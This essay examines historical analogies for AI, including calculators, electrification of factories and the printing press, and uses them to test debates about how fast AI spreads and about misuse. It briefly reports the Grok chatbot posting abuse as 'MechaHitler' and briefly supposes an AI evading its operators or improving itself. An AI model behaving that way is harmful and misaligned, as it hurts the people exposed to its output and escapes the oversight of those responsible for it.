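As an argument about misuse, the joke depends on a pen adding very little to the harm its owner could do anyway. Governments can leave pens unregulated and punish people for what they write. AI may not be very different in this respect, although it can produce far more hate speech than a person with a pen. But a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent would give its user knowledge that a pen can't. Researchers can measure how much a model adds to what people can already do, so the pen comparison works best as a hypothesis about particular kinds of misuse.

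In November 2023, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a more exact comparison, which Willison quoted on his blog. Chollet accepted that governments may need to regulate reckless uses of AI and monopolistic behaviour by its suppliers. But he thought the technology itself no more needed regulating than "databases or transistors" do, and that limiting the size of AI models would be as pointless as limiting the size of databases.

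The comparison with databases has a weakness, because a database doesn't gain new abilities when it has ten times as many entries, while GPT-3 gained one when OpenAI made it larger. A model's size therefore gives at least a rough indication of what it can do. Chollet is more convincing when he predicts that such limits will "not age well", since a fixed limit on computing power soon covers ordinary products. In 2000, Sony's new games console, the PlayStation 2, exceeded a limit on computer exports. That is a reason to revise limits often, or to base them on tested abilities instead of size, but it doesn't show that AI models are harmless.

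LeCun chose a much more dangerous machine, the turbojet, to discuss the safety of future AI. In June 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet, how to make one safe. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. LeCun thus accepts that AI could be dangerous and predicts that engineers will solve the problem. That is reasonable, but jet engines became reliable because engineers could study the ones that failed and build better ones. Part of the worry about losing control of AI is that a serious enough failure might not leave people that chance.

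In an April 2026 lecture, Yann LeCun warned that AI agents which cannot predict the results of their own actions "might be dangerous", as reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He was arguing for a different way of building AI, because he thinks language models are the wrong route to human-like intelligence. His warning is about systems that act, unlike a pen or a calculator.

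### When computers were people

The history of calculating machines also has a less comforting side. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* recounts that, from the 1700s, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the word as "a calculator, reckoner" and mentions people employed in observatories and surveying. By the late nineteenth century, many of these workers were women.

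Inventors had this work in mind from the start. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, wrote in 1852 that machinery could save mental labour just as it saved bodily labour. In 1936 Alan Turing described his theoretical computing machine by breaking down the work of a human computer, who looks at symbols on squared paper, changes one and moves on to the next step. Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s and named them after the people whose job the machines would take over.

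The job disappeared gradually. NASA still needed human computers until the 1960s, and some of them went on to work with the new machines. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of human computers there, taught herself the programming language Fortran and then taught it to her colleagues.

The claim that "we adapted to calculators" is true of schools and of society as a whole, but it leaves out the people who did calculations for a living. Pupils kept their skills because schools had a reason to keep teaching arithmetic, whereas employers had no such reason to keep paying people to do sums that a machine could do faster.

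This history also doesn't show that AI will put most people out of work. Boaz Barak notes that the loss of human computers' jobs was a tiny part of electronic computers' effect on the workforce, since scientific calculation is now only a small fraction of what people use the machines for. Human computers did one kind of task, whereas most jobs combine many. The history does suggest the hypothesis that AI will threaten an occupation most where it can do nearly all of the work, and that people and machines may work side by side for years before that happens.

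The generality of AI affects this hypothesis too. Vaughan could turn to programming because the machines that took over the arithmetic could not program themselves. If someone loses a job to a language model, the model may also be able to do much of the job they would have moved to.

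## Does the history of electricity show that AI will change society slowly?

The best-known comparison between AI and electricity comes from Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research project and co-founded the online-course company Coursera. Knowledge at Wharton reported that he told a Silicon Valley conference, "AI is the new electricity." In insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017), he lists the industries that electricity transformed, from agriculture to communication, and expects AI to do the same.

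Ng expected AI to transform industries quickly. According to Lynch (2017), he told an audience at Stanford's business school that he had a hard time thinking of an industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years". He thought companies were being held back by a lack of data and of people who could adapt AI to a particular business. He dismissed the fear of AI taking control, likening it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he saw no clear path to a sentient machine. That reason does not depend on the comparison with electricity. He was worried instead about people losing their jobs.

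Kapoor and Narayanan use the same comparison to predict slow change in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They use *normal technology* to mean that people should understand and handle AI as they have earlier general-purpose technologies. They expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, because its effects depend on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into regular use, with the changes in work, organisations and law that this requires. In a later guide to the essay, in their newsletter of the same name, they reject the label of AI sceptic and explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

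Ng and the two authors therefore agree about how widely AI will spread but disagree about how fast. Electricity reached nearly every industry, but it took much longer than several years.

### How factories changed from steam to electricity

Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a history of electricity from the economic historian Paul David, who used it in 1990 to explain a puzzle about computers. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 statement of the puzzle: "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David answered that the same had once been true of electric generators. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity did little for productivity, the amount that workers and machines produce from a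 given input.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electrification. In most of them, a single steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, work could stop in the whole factory. Friction in the shafts and belts used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

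Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. They began by replacing only the engine. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found electric motors in the basement, near the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The motors let the mill use power from a distant river, but they did not change how anyone worked on the factory floor.

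In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric, which sold motors, was probably the first to do so on a large scale, with 43 motors at its plant in Schenectady, New York. Managers could now stop one department while the others kept running. They could also change the shape of their buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very hard to power from one central shaft.

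Factories that drove machines in groups typically burned 20 to 25% less coal, but Devine found that fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product. Even at the top of both ranges, a factory would have cut its total costs by less than 1%.

The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials were carried back and forth less. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and skylights let in daylight. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric driving even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

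The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that owners had to reorganise their factories to get these results, because swapping the steam engine for a motor was not enough. Workers in the reorganised factories could set the pace of work, which the steam engine had set before.

Steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900. By 1929 electric motors supplied 78%. But productivity growth lagged behind the spread of electric power. Electric motors already provided 53% of the power in 1919, yet output per hour in manufacturing had grown by only about 12% in the previous ten years, compared with 72% in the following ten, according to figures that Devine reproduces. Many of the motors in the 1919 total were still driving shafts, in factories that had changed much less than one would guess from the power statistics.

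### Why it took so long

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives two main reasons for the delay. The old factories still worked, so it did not pay to replace them, and owners who added motors to them got only part of the benefit. Electricity from utilities was also expensive until 1914–17, when its real price fell substantially. By then the utilities had built large power stations and connected them over wide areas, partly because they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns.

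The machines were another obstacle because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Devine also notes that few manufacturers would write off equipment already installed, whereas the owner of a new plant could design it around electricity. One shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

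A third of the explanation may be unrelated to electricity. David and Wright argue that technology alone doesn't explain the surge of the 1920s, because the labour market changed at the same time. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Firms hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. Many new workers had been to high school and could learn a succession of routines. An investment boom also gave firms the chance to build new plants.

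Some historians give electricity even less of the credit. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois points out that productivity grew across many sectors in the 1920s. He thinks America's tolerance for "creative destruction", in which new firms and methods displace old ones, might explain this better than electrification or the car. David and Wright also found broad growth, with productivity accelerating in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, but they take this as a sign of a common cause such as electricity. In their data, industries that electrified more also got more output from their buildings and machines, and this link grew stronger during the decade. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the industries that electrified most may also have been building the most new factories.

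This dispute matters to the argument from electricity to AI. If wages, schools and investment explain much of the timing, then forty years is how long electricity took in the United States under conditions that may not recur, and other general-purpose technologies need not take as long.

### A hypothesis about AI

Kapoor and Narayanan do more than point to the forty years. They propose a mechanism that could slow AI down, with four stages between a discovery and its effect on society:

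1. *Invention.* Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. *Innovation.* Companies turn these methods into products that people can use.
3. *Adoption.* A person, team or firm decides to use a product and learns how.
4. *Diffusion.* Use spreads through society, and organisations, habits and laws change to suit it.

Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in the first does not produce an equally sudden change in the last. Self-driving cars, for example, took companies more than two decades to develop because the cars could not be left to learn from mistakes on public roads, as a chess program learns from games against itself. In many organisations, much of the knowledge an AI system would need is not written down, so each firm may have to work out for itself how to use AI well.

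Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. The two authors had earlier compiled a list of about fifty kinds of system that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. The software company Epic built a more complex tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known when an early warning would be useful.

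So far, the history of factories provides only a hypothesis, which researchers can test by studying firms that use AI. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter predicts slow effects even if AI itself improves rapidly. It therefore warns readers against becoming more sympathetic to its view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing, or less sympathetic because of the next breakthrough. Figures on how people work can test the hypothesis, but the solution of a famous mathematics problem can't.

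At one point, however, Kapoor and Narayanan do use the history as evidence. They write that electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to have their full effect, and that "we should expect the same to happen with AI". Without these earlier technologies, the argument still has its four stages, but the claim that AI will take decades loses most of its support. Self-driving cars and hospital software show that some uses of AI take decades, but not that most will.

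### Counting forty years from 2022

The simplest way to apply the history to AI is to copy the dates. Electricity's forty years run from Edison's power station in 1882 to about 1922. If we count the same forty years from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, they end in 2062. The spread of electric motors in factories would give these dates for AI:

| Years from the start | Electricity | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Same point for AI |
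|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1899 | Under 5% | 2039 |
| 27 | 1909 | 25% | 2049 |
| 37 | 1919 | 53% | 2059 |
| 47 | 1929 | 78% | 2069 |

This calculation depends on the choice of starting point. Someone could argue that ChatGPT was more like the cheap electricity of 1914–17 than Edison's first power station, since it put an existing technology within everyone's reach. Productivity took off in 1919, at most five years later, so the same delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end by 2027. Someone else could start in 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College hoping to make significant progress on AI in a single summer. In that case, the forty years ended in 1996. We can't tell from the history of electricity which starting point is right.

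David himself warned against this kind of forecast. In the 1999 paper, David and Wright accept that the history of electricity is a good reason not to be disappointed in computers too soon. But they insist that it implies nothing "whatsoever about the future pace" of their spread. They argue that the pace depends on private actions and public policies still to come. They add that a close match between two sets of statistics is more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same causes.

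The pace of electrification also varied between countries. Britain was late to develop large regional power networks and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Yet by the end of the 1930s British manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones, because they could adopt a well-developed technology without repeating all the pioneers' mistakes. Much of America's long delay therefore came from going first. Firms that use AI today are also going first, which supports the case for a slow start. But later firms may move much faster once someone has worked out how to organise an office around AI.

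### Which causes of the delay apply to AI?

Instead of copying the forty years, we can ask whether whatever caused them is present today, as Bartha's second condition requires.

| Cause of the delay in factories | Is there anything similar for AI? |
|---|---|
| Owners would not scrap factories that still worked | Rarely, since most firms can add AI to the computers they have |
| Cheap electricity was not widely available | No, since suppliers deliver new models over the internet at once |
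| Toolmakers had to redesign their machines | Partly, since firms must connect AI to software and records made for people |
| Owners had to reorganise the factory and its work | Yes, in many organisations |
| Utilities had to escape town regulation | Yes, in fields such as medicine, where law limits what AI may do |

The two causes of delay that David and Wright stress most, sunk capital and expensive power, apply least to AI. Data centres are expensive to build, but suppliers pay for them and most users rent what they need. Robots are an exception. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to change the world much faster, grant that companies face more barriers when they must retrofit a factory.

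AI as Normal Technology also concedes that one old obstacle to adoption has gone. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet had to buy a costly computer and put up with a slow connection, so they learned to use it gradually. Now a new AI capability reaches everyone on the day of its release. The two authors think this instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because people and organisations still need time to change how they work. But they think it explains why AI *feels* so much faster than earlier technologies, since anyone who hears of a new use must decide at once whether to take it up.

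The main remaining obstacle is reorganisation, which can be slow even when the technology is ready. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious. David writes that a new general-purpose technology usually requires changes such as new skills, forms of organisation, kinds of legal property and habits of mind, and that putting these in place typically takes "decades, rather than years".

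Two differences could shorten even this part of the delay. First, an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser without asking anybody, whereas a weaver could not put a motor on a loom without the owner's permission. Second, AI may help with the reorganising, which electric motors could not do. An AI agent might redesign a firm's procedures, rewrite its old software and train its staff. The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to help overcome obstacles in this way, including bureaucratic ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, in laws and institutions, so a better system does not remove them. For example, an agent that can rewrite a hospital's software in a day still can't decide on the hospital's behalf who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

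### What the figures on AI use show

The main figures in the original essay come from a survey of American adults. In August 2024, 40% of them used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But Kapoor and Narayanan report that most used it seldom, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

At both ends of that range, people produced about 25% more during the hours they used AI. The total gain was small mostly because they used it for so few hours. At the same rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all work hours to raise productivity by 10%.

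The survey's researchers also found that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while computers reached 20% within three. Kapoor and Narayanan object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. They think AI may well have spread more slowly by a better measure.

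Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that the essay looks at the most cautious users, but the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but they cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Alexander, who is a doctor, finds that figure plausible. In other surveys, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 62% of programmers already used it to help write code. Alexander and colleagues also describe how Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update. The company took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

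The reply also disputes that hours of use are the right measure. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop. A government official might need only one conversation with a chatbot to settle a policy that affects the whole world.

In their guide in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company deploys a model by making it available, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users turned to them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

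The gap between 76% and 12% shows how much the result depends on the question asked. A doctor who once asked ChatGPT about a drug may count towards the first figure but not the second. Neither figure measures how often an AI's answer changed a patient's treatment, which is closer to what both sides want to know.

The history of electricity gives Alexander's side some support on the boldest users. General Electric was running its own plant with groups of motors by early 1892, when electricity still drove less than 5% of the country's factory machinery. AI companies, like General Electric, sell the technology and are ahead of their customers in using it. The AI Futures Project counts them among the three users that matter most, with governments and the military. It expects these companies to use AI to build better AI, until the improvements come very quickly. Motors could help General Electric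 make more motors but could not invent better ones, so the average factory of 1900 is a poor guide to how quickly an AI company will change. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

#### Effects on the economy so far

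In 1889, seven years after Edison's power station opened, electric motors supplied only about 0.3% of the power for machinery in American factories, according to Devine. AI accounted for 0.5% of work hours within two years of the first mass-market product, by the lowest estimate in the 2024 survey.

These measures differ because the motors' share of the power shows how much machinery they could drive, while the hours people spend with AI are a poor guide to how much of the work it does. Judged by use alone, however, AI seems to be spreading faster than the table of copied dates suggests.

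There is less sign of this in the economy as a whole. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) found that much of the evidence fitted the case for AI as a normal technology. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Even radiologists, whose work had looked easy to automate, were seeing more jobs and higher pay. AI could be raising growth while something else holds it down. Still, if rapid adoption produced an immediate boom, we would expect growth to be above average.

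Studies of particular jobs point the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in April 2025 that trials of AI in realistic professional work had generally found a benefit, usually a modest one, with AI helping people more than replacing them. A few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, had already lost many jobs. In programming, AI did very well on self-contained problems, but its effect on real software projects was hard to measure and seemed modest. Since then, AI agents have become able to carry out much longer programming tasks.

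We would expect this from Kapoor and Narayanan's hypothesis. Writing code is only one step in producing software, and when it becomes faster, other steps such as testing, review and deciding what to build may still hold up the work. The newsletter describes the same pattern elsewhere, with AI speeding up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck. The factory owner who attached a motor to the old shafts had a similar experience.

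Another possible explanation is that the AI of early 2025 was too unreliable for larger projects. The gap could also close quickly if agents become good at testing and review, since firms would not need new buildings to use them. These findings fit the idea that firms gain less from AI until they change how they work, but they do not show that the change will take decades. A few years of data can't distinguish a ten-year delay from a forty-year one, because both would look much the same at this stage.

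### An attacker does not have to wait

Thompson thought the evidence so far mostly favoured the view that AI is a normal technology, but he also asked what would follow if that view was wrong and AI learned to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

Kapoor and Narayanan replied on 21 May 2026. By their account, Thompson agreed with them about jobs but feared that AI would help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He also thought governments might have to stop companies from selling models that were too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that slow diffusion, their reason for expecting gradual effects on work, is not a reason to expect misuse to be gradual, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

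A hospital that wants to use AI must train its staff, change its procedures and get legal approval, while a criminal who wants to attack the hospital's computers needs only a capable model and a weakness to exploit. Slow diffusion can make this danger worse, because the defenders are mostly organisations, which adopt AI slowly. If AI finds a flaw in widely used software, an attacker may exploit it the same day, while the hospital is still deciding when to install the fix.

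Their answer to misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on resilience, their term for spreading defences across society. They prefer resilience to restricting what companies may release, because rivals can match the most advanced models within months and restrictions also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. They support giving defenders time to prepare for new capabilities, and warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

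The same limit applies to AI escaping human control. A system could evade its operators before most firms had adopted it, since one company running it could be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan argue separately that people can keep advanced AI under control, and they say in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument without accepting this one.

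## What does the printing press tell us about AI?

People draw two separate arguments about AI from the printing press. The first is that people's fears of printing came to nothing, so today's fears of AI will too. The second is that a large language model is a new way of organising what people know, like print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of it as a mind. The second argument doesn't depend on anyone's fears having been wrong, so it could be right even if the first fails.

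### Were the fears of printing wrong?

Pitcher makes the reassuring argument about technology in general. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes an early warning about printing. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, appealed to the Doge, the ruler of Venice, against the new presses, but the Doge ignored him. De Strata complained that printers sold erotic works so cheaply that anyone could buy them, that even young girls were learning sin from the Roman poet Ovid, and that printers were growing fat while Italian writers lived like beasts in a stall.

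De Strata failed to stop printing, but he was largely right about its effects. Printing put Ovid within reach of many more readers and threatened the money that monasteries earned by copying manuscripts. Most people today are glad that anyone can buy Ovid, so they count de Strata among those who worried about nothing. But they disagree more with his values than with his predictions, so his case is poor evidence that people can't foresee what a new technology will do.

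The Transformer article concludes only that resistance to AI will probably fail. It cites Plato's complaints about writing and the alarm over radio in the 1930s, neither of which stopped the technology. It also cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. As many as a million people in Britain worked in textiles, but at most a few thousand were active Luddites, and far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost by it. The article says AI may be different, because the professionals it threatens are numerous and have great influence over politics and the media.

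The claim that nobody will manage to stop AI is a forecast about politics. It is no comfort to anyone who thinks AI is dangerous, because a harmful technology is worse if nobody manages to stop it.

### What printing did to Europe

Economists studying whole countries had found no effect of printing on productivity or income per head. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, studied cities instead. Dittmar used catalogues of early books and histories of printing to identify 205 cities that had a press by 1500, then compared their later population growth with that of other cities. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with early presses grew by 20 percentage points more on average. They grew 60% faster than otherwise similar cities.

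Printers might have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway. To rule this out, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press around 1450. Casting metal type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret for decades. People who had learned the secret in Mainz took it to other cities, and nearby ones were more likely to get a press early. Before printing, cities near Mainz had not grown significantly faster than distant ones and were no more likely to have a university. If they grew faster afterwards, printing is the most likely reason.

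They did grow faster. By this method, an early press added about 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century, though the margin of error is very wide and Dittmar could not rule out that the figure is too high. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg had no such effect.

Port cities gained the most from having an early press. Printers published hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals, which taught readers to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts, and merchants in ports had the most use for these skills. In cities without a port, the advantage was small and could have been due to chance.

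*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) used cities' distance from Mainz to study how printing affected religion. It found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. An earlier draft (Rubin, 2012) put the difference at 52.1 points, so its size depends heavily on how one sets up the calculation. The method also assumes that being near Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing. If cities near Mainz also had weaker rulers, for example, some of the effect might be due to that. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini) also found that the press influenced the adoption of Protestantism. It links the spread of the press to an older machine, the mechanical clock, since towns with clocks were 34 to 40 points more likely to have a press by 1500.

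Printing also helped spread witch-hunting. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but the authorities had seldom prosecuted them. In the fifteenth century some theologians began to describe witches as members of a satanic conspiracy. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook that combined this theory with advice on investigating, interrogating and convicting suspects. Printers brought out thirteen more editions by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620. Between 1450 and 1750, European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000.

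In 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679, witch trials tended to follow the printing of witch-hunting manuals. Cities were also more likely to begin trials when their neighbours had done so. The local climate, the strength of governments and religious rivalry affected the trials too. The theory of a satanic conspiracy was older than the press, but without printing it might have remained a concern of theologians and inquisitors.

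### Choosing the outcome and the period

The press can therefore teach a hopeful or a grim lesson, depending on what we count and when we stop counting:

| What we count | Period | Result | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of books | 1450–1500 | Fell by two-thirds | Hopeful |
| Growth of cities with early presses | 1500–1600 | 20 points more than other cities | Hopeful |
| Growth of cities with early presses | 1500–1800 | 7 points more than other cities | Mildly hopeful |
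| Growth of German cities with early presses | 1500–1800 | 18 points less than other German cities | Grim |
| Witch trials | 1450–1750 | About 45,000 executions | Grim |

The estimate also depends on the statistical method. The 7-point advantage comes from a simple comparison of averages. After allowing for differences in size, location and government, Dittmar found that an early press left a city about 35% larger in 1800 than it would otherwise have been.

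The good and bad results of printing are also hard to separate. German cities with early presses did badly partly because the Thirty Years' War, from 1618 to 1648, emptied many of them. Dittmar points out that we can't treat such wars as unrelated to printing, since Catholics and Protestants were fighting each other and print had been critical to the spread of Protestantism. The religious conflict that people used the press to promote may have cancelled out the press's economic benefits. After nearly two centuries of printing, a German in 1640 could reasonably have concluded that the people who feared it were right.

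We look back on the printing press as survivors who enjoy its cheap books, while other people suffered the harm it caused. Parmy Olson makes a similar point in the Taipei Times, arguing that comparing AI to the steam engine gives a "rose-tinted view of the future" because the engine's harm to workers is a distant memory. Olson prefers a comparison with the internet because we still feel its bad effects as well as its good ones. If the fear is extinction, looking back has a further problem. Nobody can look back on a technology that killed everyone, so our survival of earlier technologies is weaker evidence about our chances than it seems.

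Some of these results also had little to do with the machine. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) separates a technology's *structural* consequences, which follow from how it works, from its *contingent* ones, which depend on what people and institutions do with it. The end of scribes' copying errors was structural, because the press could produce thousands of identical copies. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also depended on people translating religious texts into everyday languages and on princes protecting the reformers.

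According to Dittmar's list of cities, 56 cities in what is now Italy had a press by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany, yet Italy stayed Catholic while much of Germany became Protestant. So even if AI worked exactly like a press, we could not predict its effects on society from the history of print in one country.

### A press cannot choose what to print

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the comparison has a more basic flaw. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he told the editor Nathan Gardels that the inventors of the press still decided what to print, but AI "starts to decide which books to print". In *Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but not write a new commentary on it or a new holy book, whereas AI can write both.

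Harari makes two claims here that need different evidence. Anyone with a chatbot can check the first, that AI composes new text. This already matters for propaganda, since the printers of *Malleus maleficarum* had to wait for Kramer to write it, while a language model can write a new pamphlet in seconds.

Whether AI also decides things depends on how people use it. Harari's examples include banks that let AI decide who gets a loan and universities that let it choose their students. In these cases people have handed over the decision and could presumably take it back. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, rejects Harari's view and insists that AI is a tool. But a system can still make a decision that people have handed to it, and an AI agent makes many decisions that nobody reviews.

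This difference seriously weakens the historical reassurance. Printing did all its good and harm through people. Kramer wrote the handbook, printers chose to reprint it, and magistrates chose to follow it, and any of them could have refused. Societies later made print safer by influencing such people through editors, peer review and libel laws. If an AI agent writes a text, selects its readers and sends it out without asking anyone, people have fewer chances to refuse. We can't learn from the history of print how well societies would cope with that, because no press ever wrote or distributed texts on its own.

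Even without Harari's objection, the reassurance fails on the third of the five questions. It concludes that the fears of AI will prove unfounded from the fact that people feared both AI and the printing press, but being feared does not make a technology harmless. As one reader of the Transformer article commented, Plato was wrong about writing, but the critics of social media algorithms were essentially right.

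A better version of the argument would rely on a different shared property, that both technologies make information much easier to produce and spread. AI plainly does this, and the history of the press includes a mechanism for adapting, since societies built institutions that dealt with some of the harm. This supports the modest conclusion that societies can adapt to a flood of information, though adapting may take centuries and many people may die in the meantime. It gives no reason to think that people will keep control of AI, because nobody ever had to keep control of a press in that sense.

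### AI as a way of organising what people know

The second argument comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), written by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. They argue that it is "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. They think these models let people use information that others have accumulated, and that we should compare them with earlier inventions that did the same.

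They compare models with two kinds of invention. *Cultural technologies*, such as writing and print, change how ideas pass from one mind to another. Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the four, describes language models as a cultural technology, a new form of information retrieval. Electricity has also changed culture, but it is not a cultural technology, because its main function is not to pass on ideas.

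*Social technologies*, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, help large numbers of people coordinate by producing summaries. When a bad harvest raises the price of wheat, a baker can respond to the price without knowing anything about the harvest. The summary is useful because it leaves so much out, and nobody can work back from the price to everything that influenced it. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries *lossy*.

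On this account, a language model is a lossy summary of an enormous amount of writing, and people can use it by asking questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models lack abilities that agents have. People and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and come up with new goals. They argue that a large model only samples and generates text or images, and that it makes things up because it has no conception of truth. They predict that more data and computing power will not turn it into an agent. They accept that some other kind of AI might become one, since human brains show that it is possible.

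#### What the theory predicts

AI can be classed with print and still be important. Farrell and colleagues think it could affect society more than people expect, as print and markets did. The theory suggests where to look for these effects.

The clearest prediction is that models will do worst in unusual cases, because developers train them to do well on average. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi apply this to governments that use AI to summarise letters from the public. A language model is good at grouping common complaints, but it may miss the one letter that reports a problem nobody knew about, and that letter may be the most valuable. Researchers could test this by hiding such letters among ordinary ones.

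The theory also predicts struggles over who controls the summaries. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good wheat into poor wheat until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to produce similar disputes, in which people can tell that a system is working against them but can't say what it has left out. More generally, Farrell and colleagues expect AI to shift power from those who supply its data to those who can make full use of it.

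Other predictions are less definite. AI might make culture more uniform, because models reproduce what is common. It might also make culture more varied, if developers build groups of models with different perspectives and let them debate. A theory that allows for both outcomes is useful for choosing what to study, but neither outcome would refute it. Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future.

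Qadri and colleagues find an important difference between two cultural technologies, the library catalogue and the language model. A catalogue points to a book, so readers can see who made a claim and judge it accordingly. A language model blends its sources before it answers, so a sentence from a scientific paper may sound just like one from a chat forum. Adding citations only partly solves this problem. Farrell and colleagues compare models to library catalogues when they deny that models are agents. Even if models aren't agents, we can't assume they are as easy to check as catalogues.

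#### Can a cultural technology invent things?

*Imitation versus Innovation (2023)*, a forerunner of the theory, concluded that language models help people find what others already know but "are not innovators themselves". This no longer holds for AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites work on AI systems that produce new game strategies and scientific results. Its main example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. It had learned the move by playing against itself instead of imitating people.

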